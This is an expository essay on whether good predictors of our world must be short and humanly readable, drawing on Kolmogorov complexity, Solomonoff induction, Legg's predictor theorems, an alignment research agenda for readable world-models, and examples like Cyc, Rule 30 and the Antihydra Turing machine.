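# Whether the programs that predict our world are short and understandable

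## The question and the concepts it needs

A computer program can serve as a scientific theory by printing the data that people observed. A predictor is a program that takes the observations so far and outputs the next one, or probabilities for it. Short programs vary in how easy they are to follow, and some confuse nearly everyone who reads them. Nobody knows whether our universe is regular enough that predicting it well rarely requires such confusing programs. The question draws on algorithmic information theory, which is the mathematics of program length, and on the old philosophical question of why people can understand nature at all. It also matters in practice because many of the best predictors now in use are neural networks, whose workings people can only partly understand.

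### The exchange of September 2025

The question took its present form in the comments under *Research Agenda* (2025), a blog post by Thane Ruthenis, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). The post, published on 22 September 2025, set out a plan for producing a world-model that people could read. A world-model here is a store of knowledge about the world that is rich enough to yield new science, with no agent attached that pursues its own goals. Ruthenis compared reading it to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, which is hard but which people know how to do.

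The proposal is to compress a large and varied body of data by searching for the shortest description that reproduces it without loss. A strong enough compressor would have to exploit the regularities in the data, so its output would contain them. Ruthenis grants that neural networks may contain similar structure, but nobody knows how to decode it. The plan therefore measures the length of a description written in a language that people already read, such as Python.

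Python's concepts may suit the universe badly. In that case the compressor would use some bits to define a better language and write the rest of the description in that. Ruthenis argued that the shortest definition would build the new language out of Python in small steps, because a black box such as a neural network would be too long, with every parameter adding to its length. Each step would be locally simple, meaning that it fits in human working memory once the reader knows the earlier steps. A reader could trace the definition of any unfamiliar term back to plain Python, then work forward again.

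A commenter on *Research Agenda* pointed out that the plan depends on a strong hypothesis, that there is a language that stays readable no matter what someone explains in it. Python may be more readable than C, but some Python programs are still very hard to understand, and not only because of their length, since a terser program is sometimes harder to follow. The commenter suggested that perhaps the claim was that nobody will encounter such programs, because the universe is understandable. Ruthenis answered, "That's indeed where some of the hope lies, yep!"

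The words "some of" allow for a second remedy. Ruthenis expected some code-golfing, which is writing a program in as few characters as possible at the expense of clarity, and thought practical adjustments to the search could reduce it. But these adjustments help only if a readable program of nearly the same length exists, which depends on the universe.

### Program length as a measure

Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently founded algorithmic information theory in the 1960s. In *On the intelligibility of the universe*, Chaitin (2002) describes its central idea as a calculation that takes a scientific theory as input and produces empirical data as output. The theory is worth having when the input is much smaller than the output. For example, a few lines of code for the law of gravitation, together with the masses, positions and speeds of the planets on one date,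 can replace centuries of astronomical tables.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it, in a fixed programming language. In symbols, for a string x and a language U,

K(x) = the smallest |p| such that U(p) = x,

where |p| is the length of program p. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very low complexity, since a one-line loop prints it. So do the first million binary digits of π, although they look like noise. A million tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because the shortest way to produce the record is to write it out inside the program.

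The choice of language changes a string's complexity by at most a constant. Suppose a string has a program of 5,000 bits in language B, and someone has written an interpreter for B in language A. The interpreter followed by the 5,000-bit program is a program in A for the same string. So for any string, the complexity in A exceeds the complexity in B by at most the length of the interpreter, and the same reasoning works in the other direction. This result, the invariance theorem, is reassuring for very large bodies of data but less so for small ones. If the interpreter takes a million bits, which of two 1,000-bit strings is simpler can depend on the language. Chaitin lists the unimportance of the language among the theory's "hidden assumptions" and calls it debatable. He adds that real programming languages change over time, and the length of the program for a given task changes with them.

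No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Suppose that one could, and that it was a million bits long. A slightly longer program could then use it to go through all strings in order, stop at the first one with a complexity above two million bits, and print it. But then a program of little more than a million bits would have printed a string that no program of two million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. So although anyone can show that a file has low complexity by giving a short program that prints it, there is no general way to show that no shorter program exists. Chaitin proves a related result about programs he calls elegant, meaning that no smaller program in the same language produces the same output. A formal mathematical theory cannot prove that a program is elegant if the program is substantially larger than the theory, where the theory's size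 is the size of the program that generates its theorems. The astronomer John Barrow, whom Chaitin quotes, concluded that even if physicists had the shortest possible theory of everything, they could not prove that there was no simpler one.

A predictor that outputs probabilities can also be used to describe data, if we add the information needed to correct its predictions. An observation to which it gave probability P takes about −log₂ P bits to describe. Suppose a predictor gives 90% probability to one of the two values of each bit in a stream, and is right nine times in ten. Describing the stream then takes about 0.47 bits per observed bit, plus the length of the predictor, which is counted once. A predictor that always gives 50% saves nothing. In this sense, predicting data well amounts to describing it briefly, provided that the predictor is short compared with the data.

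### Most data do not compress

That any short description exists is a substantial fact about a body of data, as a simple count shows. There are 2ⁿ different strings of n bits. To shorten one of them by more than 10 bits, a program must have at most n − 11 bits, and the number of programs of that length or less is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1.

Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits can be shortened by more than 10 bits. That is fewer than 1 in 1,024. For example, there are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits but only 1,023 programs of nine bits or fewer.

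The argument holds in every programming language because it depends only on the number of programs. The proportion of files that can be shortened falls very fast as the saving grows. A one-megabyte file has 8 million bits, and fewer than one in 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ of all possible files that size can be shortened by more than 1%. Ordinary text files shrink by much more than that under the compression software on any laptop, which would almost never happen if the world produced its data by fair coin tosses.

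### The universal prior

Solomonoff put program length to work in prediction. Imagine feeding a computer a program chosen by coin tosses, one toss for each bit. The chance of hitting on a particular program of length |p| is 2^(−|p|), so a program that is 10 bits longer than another is 1,024 times less likely to come up. The universal prior assigns to a string x the total chance of all programs whose output begins with x:

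M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Each program must mark its own end, so that none is the beginning of another; otherwise the sum could exceed 1. To predict the next bit after x, we compare M(x followed by 0) with M(x followed by 1). Every program that fits the observations so far counts toward the prediction, in line with Epicurus's advice to keep all the explanations that agree with the facts, but short programs have most of the weight, as Occam's razor suggests. Like Kolmogorov complexity, the universal prior is uncomputable. A computer can approach its values from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but there is no general way to compute how close the results are.

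The universal prior weights a program only by its length, so a clear program and an inscrutable one count equally if they have the same length and fit the same data. Any reasons for trusting the prior as a guide to our world are therefore reasons to expect short programs, and a further argument is needed to expect readable ones.

### From Leibniz to Chaitin

People asked why nature is intelligible long before there were computer programs. In the *Discourse on Metaphysics* of 1686, in a passage that Chaitin quotes, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that God had chosen the world that is "the simplest in hypotheses and the richest in phenomena". He compared it to a line in geometry that is easy to construct and has remarkable and far-reaching properties. Chaitin sees an early form of his own theory in this passage. In his diagram, ideas pass through the mind of God and come out as the world, just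 as a program passes through a computer and comes out as data. Leibniz also saw that the claim has to include simplicity, since any world obeys some rule if the rule can be as complicated as one likes.

Later scientists kept the idea of economy without the theology. In 1893 Ernst Mach described science as the problem of presenting the facts as completely as possible with the least thought. Albert Einstein gave the puzzle its best-known form in his 1936 essay "Physics and Reality". In a footnote, Chaitin translates the German sentence word for word as "The eternally incomprehensible about the world is its comprehensibility." Einstein also made a less familiar point in the essay that bears directly on readable predictors. As physics advances, he wrote, its logical basis becomes simpler but moves further from experience, and the path of thought from the principles to anything observable grows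 harder and longer. In 1950 he conceded that a sceptic would call the belief in simple premises a "miracle creed", but replied that the development of science had borne it out to an amazing extent.

Chaitin's lecture, written for a 2002 meeting of the German Philosophical Society in Bonn, turns this tradition into the thesis that comprehension is compression. Understanding some facts means having a program that produces them and is much smaller than they are, so a law as complicated as the observations explains nothing.

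Chaitin acknowledges that the thesis ignores running time, so a tiny program that needs longer than the age of the universe to produce its output still counts as an excellent theory. Even if simple laws govern the world, deducing its behavior from them may be slow and difficult, and he suggests that much of the apparent complexity around us comes from the length of that deduction. He also wonders whether the universe, and biology in particular, might be complicated, in which case the emphasis on simplicity "says more about us than it says about the universe".

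The 2025 commenter questioned whether comprehension is the same as compression. Programmers regularly meet short Python programs that nobody can follow, which would be impossible if the two were the same. Anyone who accepts that such programs exist has to say what besides shortness would make the universe's program understandable.

### Four claims inside the hope

Ruthenis's hope contains at least four claims. Each claim after the first builds on the previous one, but could be false even if the previous one is true.

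The compressibility claim is that the data our world produces have descriptions much shorter than the data themselves. The claim would be false in a world whose data were the results of coin tosses.

The modularity claim is that those short descriptions divide into parts that can be learned separately. The claim would be false of a world whose only observable is a stream of a billion bits from the kind of generator that ciphers use, which stretches a secret 128-bit key into a long sequence that looks random. The generator's code and the key together take up tens of thousands of bits, so the world is extremely compressible, but it can't be learned a little at a time. An observer who has the code and all but one of the key bits right will predict a stream that matches the real one in about half its places, which is no better than guessing each bit by flipping a fair coin.

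Ruthenis gave a general argument for expecting a compressed description to be modular. The shortest description stores each shared piece of information once, and one way to do that is to put what the parts of a system have in common into a higher-level variable. This works when the parts share something simpler than themselves. The description of the cipher world also stores everything once, but it has no levels.

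So the support for modularity has to come from observing our own world, and Ruthenis looked for it in how people think. People understand a body through its organs, tissues and cells, and an economy through its actors and forces. They also reason from larger scales to smaller ones. For example, an analyst can predict how a recession will affect one company without working out its effect on all the others. Ruthenis inferred that the universe itself is well-abstracting, meaning that summaries of it at several scales follow simple laws of their own.

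Parts that can be learned separately may still be hard to understand. The readability claim is that each part is simple enough for a person to understand, given the parts already learned. Suppose a panel has 12 switches and 1,000 lamps. Each lamp has its own table, which lists whether the lamp is on or off for each of the 4,096 possible switch settings, and the tables have no pattern. The panel is modular, because an observer can learn any lamp's table without attending to the other lamps. It is also compressible. Recording every switch and lamp takes 1,012 bits per moment, or about a billion bits over a million moments. With the tables, which take about 4.1 million bits, each moment needs only 12 bits for the switches, so the total is about 16 million. But nobody could hold even one table in mind, and the only explanation for why a lamp lights is its entry in the table.

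People disagree about how much of human knowledge passes this test. Ruthenis offered the human mind as an existence proof that someone can read at least one powerful world-model, because people can inspect and use the concepts in their own. Another commenter under *Research Agenda* called this false for the vast majority of domains, at least for people who are good at them. Ruthenis answered that every concept a person can retrieve and reason with, from cats to grammar, is an example, but granted that people cannot break most concepts down into basic operations and have to reverse-engineer their own intuitions. The commenter replied that science is a collective effort, and a group can accumulate only what its members can explain to one another. The record of science will therefore look readable even if many of the steps inside a single scientist's head, such as judging which problems are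 promising, are not. This weakens the existence proof considerably, because the readable part of human knowledge may be just the part that people could explain to one another. The commenter also guessed, with "huge uncertainty", that if people understood a world-model drawn from a future GPT-10 as well as they understand their own, it would be about as useful as GPT-6, four generations earlier in OpenAI's series of language models.

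The discovery claim is that a process which searches for compact, accurate predictors will arrive at the readable ones. Suppose that all a predictor has to do is say which years are leap years in the Gregorian calendar. The rule is easy to state: a leap year is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. In Python, with y for the year, a direct version is

`y % (4 if y % 100 else 400) == 0`

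and another version is

`y % (4 if y % 25 else 16) == 0`

The two programs agree on every year. The version with 25 and 16 is two characters shorter, so a search that ranks accurate programs by length alone will rank it higher. But the rule about centuries is no longer visible in it, and a reader has to work out that a multiple of 25 that is also divisible by 16 is a multiple of 400. This is a small nuisance in a one-line program, but if every line in a description of millions of lines were shortened this way, the search could return something that nobody can use, even if a readable version existed.

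A search can also fail by never reaching the short program. Ruthenis is optimistic here mainly because, again, humans acquire their world-models with a reasonable amount of computation. On this view, the failure of earlier attempts to learn symbolic structures directly isn't evidence against the plan, because only the final output needs to be readable, and the stages leading to it may be unreadable.

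The plan does not yet include a procedure that does this. One obstacle is that a system needs many samples of cats to learn what a cat is, but it already needs some idea of a cat to pick those samples out of raw data. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, which Ruthenis published three days after the agenda, is about how to cut raw data into usable samples. Ruthenis asks readers for ways to formalise the problem, rules of thumb that might solve it, and almost anything else related, "since the map is pretty blank".

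## How complex a predictor has to be

Another commenter under *Research Agenda* argued that a program can become more capable only by becoming more complicated, even in a well-abstracting universe. No improvement in the search could answer this objection. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved the theorem behind it in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). The theorem is sound, but it is about predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity, and a predictor of our world has to learn only one sequence.

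### The sequence, its law and its predictor

Legg considers infinite sequences of bits that some program can generate, and predictors that guess each bit outright instead of giving probabilities. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only a finite number of mistakes, so that from some point on every guess is right. Nobody has to know when the predictor reaches that point, and it can use any amount of time, memory and data.

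Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times and then repeats the results forever. The sequence is about as complex as the tosses, at roughly a million bits. The law that it repeats every million places is much shorter. A predictor for the sequence can also be very short. At each step it finds the shortest block whose repetition would produce the record so far, and guesses that the repetition will continue. By the time the sequence has gone round twice, the predictor has found the right block and makes no more mistakes. The same few lines of code will learn any repeating sequence, even one with a block of a trillion random bits.

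Legg therefore introduces a separate measure, the length of the shortest predictor that learns a given sequence, which we can call the sequence's predictor complexity. This differs from the complexity of what remains after the early part of the sequence. However many bits of the repeating sequence have passed, the rest still contains all million tosses, so a program that generates it needs about a million bits.

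No sequence has a predictor complexity much above its Kolmogorov complexity. Anyone with a program that generates the sequence can turn it into a predictor by adding a few instructions: count the bits observed so far, run the generator until it has produced one more than that, and output the last one. So for any sequence ω that a program can generate,

0 ≤ predictor complexity of ω ≤ K(ω) + c,

where c is the length of the added instructions. The repeated coin tosses are near the bottom of this range.

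### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

For every predictor there is a sequence of bits that it gets wrong at every step. A program can generate this sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the bits so far, starting with none, and outputting the opposite of its guess. The program consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

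The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. Take a predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 in a tie. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence begins with 1. Its next guess is 1, so the next bit is 0, which produces another tie. The sequence therefore alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, and the predictor gets every bit wrong.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces the idea to an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's program of inductive logic. Putnam took Carnap to be looking for a universal formal method of learning from experience. Putnam required such a method to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be something a computer could carry out, and he proved that no method meets both conditions.

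The generator can also defeat a predictor that outputs probabilities. At each step it can output a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 50%, so the predictor does no better than one that always gives 50%. Solomonoff's method learns every computable sequence, but only because the method is uncomputable, so no program can generate the sequence that would defeat it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that Putnam's argument applies to every computable approximation of the method, so defending the method because it converges on the truth is in tension with defending it because it can be approximated.

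### Learning every sequence up to a given complexity

Since no program can learn every computable sequence, Legg asked what it takes to learn all the simple ones. Suppose a predictor p learns every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of n bits or less. The opposite-bit sequence for p has a complexity of at most K(p) + c. But p fails on that sequence, so its complexity must be greater than n. It follows that

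K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must therefore be about a million bits long. The commenter had this theorem in mind.

Legg also showed that such a predictor needs to be only slightly longer than n bits. Some programs of n bits or fewer go on printing bits for ever, while others stop or get stuck. Let h be the number that go on for ever. The predictor has h written into its code. After k observations, it runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then picks one whose first k bits match the record and outputs that program's next bit. Without h, there would be no way to tell how long to wait, because a program that has stopped printing may be stuck or merely slow. Once the record is long enough, only the h endless programs can print k + 1 bits, and the record is enough to tell their sequences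 apart, so the predictor makes no more mistakes. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of n bits or fewer, so writing down h takes roughly n + 2 log₂ n bits, and the rest of the code has a fixed length. The shortest predictor for all sequences of complexity up to n is therefore between about n and about n + 2 log₂ n bits long.

This predictor is long but understandable. A reader could not work out the value of h, and the predictor would take impractically long to run, but the reader could follow every line of its code. The only long item in the code is a number whose meaning is clear. So the theorem does not show that predictors that have to be complex also have to be unreadable.

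Legg's incompleteness result limits what we can prove about these predictors. For any consistent formal system that can express the statement "program p learns every sequence of complexity up to n", there is a value of n above which the system can't prove the statement for any program, although it is true of infinitely many. Legg puts this value at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language.

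The proof is a variant of the proof that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If the system could prove such a statement for a very large n, a short program could search for that proof and print the predictor p it is about. The search program needs only the rules of the formal system and about log₂ n bits for the number n. But p has a complexity of at least about n bits, so no program that short can print it.

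Legg concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. That may be so, but the limit applies only to proofs that a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, not to proofs about a particular kind of data. For example, we can prove that the short program above learns every repeating sequence, including those with a complexity far above 1,000 bits.

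### Single sequences that need long predictors

The theorem about all sequences up to n leaves open whether each sequence has a short predictor of its own. Legg proved that some do not. The proof uses a program that counts the mistakes of every predictor shorter than n bits and always copies the guess of the one with the fewest so far. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what this program guesses, so the predictor with the fewest mistakes is wrong at every step. Because there are only finitely many of these predictors, the number of mistakes grows without limit for all of them, and none can learn the sequence. The sequence's complexity is only slightly more than n bits, because specifying the copying program takes little more than a count of how many programs shorter than n bits are valid predictors.

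If our world produced a sequence like this, the commenter's pessimism about length would be justified. But Legg also proved that such sequences are extremely slow to compute. A single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program, from some point on, produces the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After n observations, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It keeps those that match the observations and have printed a further bit, then predicts the bit printed by the first of them in a fixed order. Programs that contradict the observations or run too slowly are excluded, and the predictor eventually settles on one that is right from then on. The argument also works if the limit is 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, so any sequence that only a long predictor can learn must take even longer than that to compute.

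### What follows for one world

A world of fixed size that a computer can simulate step by step falls well within Legg's limit. Each step may take a lot of computation, but the amount does not grow, while 2ⁿ doubles with every observation. So if our observations came from such a world, one short program would eventually predict them perfectly, however complicated the world was. The main theorem gives no reason to expect otherwise, because its proof depends on sequences built to defeat a particular predictor. A rock-paper-scissors player who has a copy of an opponent's strategy can choose moves to defeat it, but the weather can't respond to a forecaster's predictions.

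However, after just 100 bits of data, Legg's short predictor would need more than 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess. It could also be wrong throughout human history and still count as having learned the sequence, as long as it was right from then on. Legg acknowledged that the problem becomes trivial if the time to generate a sequence is limited but the predictor's time is not. He suggested limiting both and asking how quickly the predictor learns, but called that a much more difficult problem.

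A short program can make predictions by combining many other predictors. It gives each one a starting weight, averages their probabilities, and shifts weight toward those that do well. Sterkenburg proves that on any sequence, the combination's total log loss, in bits, exceeds that of any one predictor in the collection by at most −log₂ of that predictor's starting weight. Under the universal prior, a predictor that is 10,000 bits long has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the combination's total loss is at most 10,000 bits higher than that predictor's, even over a record of trillions of bits. *Proof idea*, a blog post on learning theory, applies the same reasoning with limits on time and memory. If some program within those limits predicts the data well enough, a combination of all programs within the limits has only a bounded amount of extra error. The code that does the combining is short and contains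 no facts about the world, but it is hopelessly slow because it has to run an enormous number of programs.

A predictor that must answer in a reasonable time may need to be much longer than the law behind its data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned to play board games better than any human by playing against itself. The rules of the games and the learning algorithm are easy to describe, and the program used no human games, yet the networks it produced are large. With unlimited time, a player could work out the best move from the rules alone. AlphaZero has limited time, so it needs stored knowledge about positions that would take too long to derive from the rules during a game.

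Finzi and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict the state of a cellular automaton many steps ahead. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that switch on or off at each step according to their own state and that of their neighbors, and the rule for this one fits in a single line. Some networks had to give the final state directly. With more computing power, their predictions improved and the measured amount of structure in the networks grew, probably because they were learning to recognize more kinds of moving patterns and what happens when these collide. Other networks could write out the intermediate steps. They did worse than the first group until they had a certain amount of computing power, then suddenly did better. The estimated length of the learned program also fell sharply at that point, probably because they had found the one-line rule and were applying it repeatedly.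 The researchers expect such drops to be rare with natural data, where more computing power should normally reveal more structure.

In another experiment, the data came from a table that gave, for each of eight symbols, the probability of each symbol coming next. The networks saw some rows of the table and then a sequence of 512 symbols generated from it. To predict well, they had to look up the rows they were given and estimate the missing ones from the sequence, and they learned to do both. The process that generated the data never estimates anything, so a good predictor can need methods that the process it predicts doesn't use. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer than the generator a good predictor may have to be. This is a better reason than Legg's theorem to expect long predictors in our world, because it applies to a single source of data and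 to machines that people can build.

### Learners and learned models

Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, used Legg's theorem in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) to question the hope of making AI safe by writing a beautiful algorithm for intelligence. He called the essay "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification". He thinks a fairly short program could be enough to start with, but expects it to become very complicated as it learns and approaches the limits of what is possible.

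His example is the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Its learning algorithm is fairly simple, but people don't much care how well it predicts during training. By the time they use the transformer, it has become a language model that can pick up new patterns from the text it is given. Wyeth compares this trained model, which is highly complicated, to the predictors in Legg's theorem.

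A learning program and what it has learned can have very different lengths. Legg's theorem counts only the length of the program, not the record of observations it reads, which contains whatever it has learned. For example, the program that finds repeating blocks is still only a few lines long after reading a million coin tosses. But it needs the record of those tosses to predict the next one, so a complete description of what it has learned would be a million bits longer than the program.

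The theorem applies to a language model in two ways. If the training text counts as the observations, the predictor is the short training program. The theorem then implies that this program can never learn some fairly simple sequences, but it doesn't imply anything about how large the trained model has to be. Wyeth takes the trained model as the predictor and the text it reads in use as the observations. The theorem then sets an upper limit on how general the model can be, since it can't learn every sequence that is much more complex than itself. But language models don't come close to this limit, because they do a limited amount of computing for each word and so can't learn every sequence that a short but slow program generates. Their size must have some other explanation, such as the number of facts they store or the need to answer quickly.

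Wyeth also cites a theorem by the computer scientist Manuel Blum that some problems have no fastest program, because any program that solves them can be replaced by a much faster one. A commenter explained that the faster programs in Blum's proof replace long computations with tables of stored answers. Blum's problems are artificial, but AlphaZero involves the same tradeoff, a longer program that runs faster.

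A commenter replying to Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, drew a broader conclusion from Legg's theorem. The commenter inferred that AI systems will inevitably become more complicated as they improve, so their learned parts will become harder to interpret. This assumes that more powerful systems must be more complex, and that more complex systems must be harder to interpret. For a single world, the first assumption doesn't follow from the theorem, although limits on computing time support it. Ruthenis rejected the second.

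### Whether Wikipedia is a good comparison

Ruthenis knew of Legg's result but said he had not looked into it in depth. In his reply under *Research Agenda*, he took it to mean only that powerful predictors have high Kolmogorov complexity, which does not make them a "monolithic, irreducibly complex mess". Wikipedia is also far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people can use it because they look up only what they need. Ruthenis thinks the world divides up in a similar way.

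This reply to the theorem works because an object's Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how easy the object is to use. Suppose we encrypt all of Wikipedia with a 128-bit key. The encrypted file has almost the same complexity as the original, because a short program containing the key can turn either into the other. But a reader can find the article on tires in the original and can't read any of the encrypted file. We can't infer from a theorem about total length which of the two a powerful predictor would resemble.

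For the same reason, the comparison is not evidence that a predictor would be like the readable file. Wikipedia is easy to navigate because its editors wrote it for people, divided it into articles and added links. A search for compact predictors has no editors, so any readable pieces in its output would have to come from the structure of the world.

Wikipedia also does not predict anything until somebody reads it, and readers bring a lot of knowledge with them. Lenat (1995) gives examples: nobody eats while asleep, a person's nose is normally visible but the heart is not, and cutting a lump of peanut butter in two leaves two smaller lumps, while sawing a table in two does not leave two smaller tables. Lenat observed that such statements are unlikely to appear even in children's encyclopedias, because writers assume that everyone knows them. A predictor has to contain the common sense that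 Wikipedia's readers supply, as well as some way of deciding which articles matter for a given question. People find these parts of their knowledge the hardest to spell out, so their ability to navigate Wikipedia is weak evidence that they could navigate a complete world-model.

### The number of facts

Byrnes has a different argument for expecting inscrutable models, based on the world's detail rather than on Legg's theorem. He made an early version of it in a comment on Wyeth's essay, responding to a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, that neural networks are inscrutable. Byrnes asked whether the source code of Yudkowsky's alternative would contain facts such as "tires are usually black". If so, he argued, the plan is unrealistic, and the code would be horribly complicated anyway because the world is complicated. If not, the code must define an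 algorithm that learns such facts. That algorithm might well be simple and legible, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, a 2020 language model that Yudkowsky counted as inscrutable.

The argument is convincing about length. Even if a short law of physics implied every fact about tires, a predictor would still need to store those facts, because nobody could work out the color of tires by simulating the history of the Earth. A practical predictor must have millions of such facts in its learned model, even if its learning algorithm fits on a page. So Ruthenis can't answer Byrnes by proposing a short, clear learning algorithm, because he plans to make the learned model readable, and the learned model has to be long.

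Adding facts to a model makes it longer, but each fact can still be as easy to understand as "tires are usually black." The clearest example is Cyc, which Lenat started in 1984 to write common sense into a computer by hand. In *CYC*, his 1995 report, he counted about a million handwritten axioms and a person-century of work. By the end, Cyc had about 30 million assertions, had cost $200 million and had taken 2,000 person-years, according to Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). Reading every assertion, at one every ten seconds for eight hours a day, would take more than 28 years, but a person with a question about tires could skip nearly all of them.

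Cyc did not become the general intelligence that Lenat had hoped for, and Liu considers it a failure. This is strong evidence against writing a world-model by hand, but weaker evidence against Ruthenis's plan, in which a machine would write it. A more serious difficulty for his plan is that a statement like "tires are usually black" leaves out detail that a good predictor needs. Some tires are white, and black ones look brown when muddy or gray when dusty. The predictor needs probabilities for these cases, and they depend on the weather, the road, the type of vehicle and much else. If these dependencies can be broken down into more plain statements, the model just gets longer. But if they consist of thousands of small numerical adjustments that make sense only in combination, then "tires are usually black" is a readable summary of something unreadable, and a model made of such summaries would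 predict less well than the network it was meant to replace.

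## Short programs that people cannot understand

A practical predictor of our world has to be long because the world contains so many facts. Its length makes it hard to read, but some programs of only a few lines have also baffled everyone who has studied them. Whether these short programs are impossible to understand depends on what understanding requires.

### Four senses of understanding

A person can understand a program in several senses. They can hold it in mind, which means remembering all its instructions and being able to carry out any of them. They can foresee its output, which is harder and means saying what the program will print after a trillion steps without working through them. They can prove what it will do, using an argument that covers all of its future behavior, such as a proof that it never stops. They can also reach it by locally simple steps, learning it through a series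 of definitions and inferences that each fit in working memory. Ruthenis's plan promises a world-model that people can understand in this last sense.

The orbit of a single planet around a star is easy to understand in all four senses. Anyone can remember that the planet follows an ellipse and moves faster when it is closer to the star. An astronomer can find its position in a million years with no more work than finding its position next week, by subtracting the complete orbits and solving one equation for the time left over. Newton proved that the ellipse follows from his law of gravitation, and physics students learn the proof a step at a time.

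Shortened code is different. Here is a complete Python program:

```
k=P=1
while 1:
 if P%k:print(k)
 P*=k*k;k+=1
```

The program is easy to memorize, and anyone who knows a little Python can carry out each instruction. But few readers will see that it prints the prime numbers. When the program tests a number k, P is the square of the product of all the smaller numbers, and P%k is the remainder when P is divided by k. If k is not prime, it is the product of two smaller numbers. Both appear as separate factors in P, even if they are equal, because P is a square. So P is a multiple of k and the remainder is 0. If k is prime, a result called Wilson's theorem says that the product of all the smaller numbers is one less than a multiple of k. Its square is then one more than a multiple of k, so the remainder is 1 and the program prints k.

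With this explanation, a reader can predict what the program will print and prove the prediction correct. Each step is simple. But Wilson's theorem appears nowhere in the code, because the program runs without it, so a reader who has never heard of the theorem would have to discover it.

In Rule 30, a cellular automaton that the physicist Stephen Wolfram studied, each cell copies the previous state of its left neighbor at each step, but reverses it if the cell itself or its right neighbor was on. If we start with a single cell switched on, the column below that cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and continues to look like coin tosses. In 2019 Wolfram offered prizes for proofs that the column never settles into a repeating pattern and that zeros and ones are equally common in the long run. Nobody at that time knew how to find the billionth digit without doing roughly the work of computing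 the rows above it. People could keep the whole rule in mind and still be unable to predict its output or prove some basic facts about it. Chaitin mentions another of Wolfram's automata, Rule 110, which has an equally short rule and can carry out any computation that a computer can.

In the cipher world, where the only observable is the output of a generator with a secret 128-bit key, understanding depends on having the key. The code consists of operations such as shifting and adding bits, all of which an engineer can explain. Anyone with the key can compute the output quickly, and with many generators can skip straight to the billionth block. Cryptographers believe that a person who knows every line of the code but not the key can do no better than guess the next bit, though nobody has proved this for any such generator. The key is a record of 128 coin tosses, so there is nothing about it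 to understand.

### Antihydra in full

A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Its head sits over one cell at a time, and the machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. The current state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Antihydra is a Turing machine with six states and two symbols, 0 and 1:

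| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, state B | write 1, go right, state A |
| B | write 0, go left, state C | write 1, go left, state E |
| C | write 1, go left, state D | write 1, go left, state C |
| D | write 1, go left, state A | write 0, go left, state B |
| E | write 1, go left, state F | write 1, go right, state E |
| F | halt | write 0, go right, state A |

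Each of the 12 boxes can hold any of 25 entries, so about 56 bits are enough to specify the whole machine. It starts in state A on a tape of zeros. The question is whether it ever halts.

The table gives no hint of an answer. But BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* shows that the machine keeps returning to an orderly arrangement: a block of a ones, a single zero, a block of b ones, and the head just to the right in state E. We can write this arrangement as (a, b). The machine first reaches it after 11 steps, at (0, 4). The head then travels back and forth, and each round trip takes two ones from the block of b and adds three ones to a new block on its right. When the old block runs out, the new one is therefore about one and a half times as long. What happens at the end depends on whether b was even or odd:

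- If b is even, (a, b) becomes (a + 2, 3b/2 + 2).
- If b is odd and a is more than 0, (a, b) becomes (a − 1, (3b + 3)/2).
- If b is odd and a is 0, the machine halts.

The first seven arrangements are (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36), (7, 56) and (9, 86). The machine takes 47 steps to get from the first to the second, and 2,713 to get from the sixth to the seventh.

Adding 4 to each value of b makes the pattern clearer. The numbers become 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, and each is the previous number plus half of itself, rounded down. The website bbchallenge, where amateurs and professionals study such machines together, therefore puts the problem in plain English. Start with 8 and keep adding half, rounding down. Will there ever have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones? In Python, with c as the running score, the same process is

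```
h, c = 8, 0
while c >= 0:
    c += -1 if h % 2 else 2
    h += h // 2
```

A patient reader could check every step from the table to these four lines by hand, so Antihydra is understandable in the sense of locally simple steps. It is also easy to hold in mind. The new rule lets us look much further ahead, because each application replaces about 2.25 times as many machine steps as the one before. A formula gives the nth number as K × 1.5ⁿ, rounded down, plus 1, for some constant K. But this is not a shortcut unless someone finds a way to calculate the digits of K without first computing the sequence.

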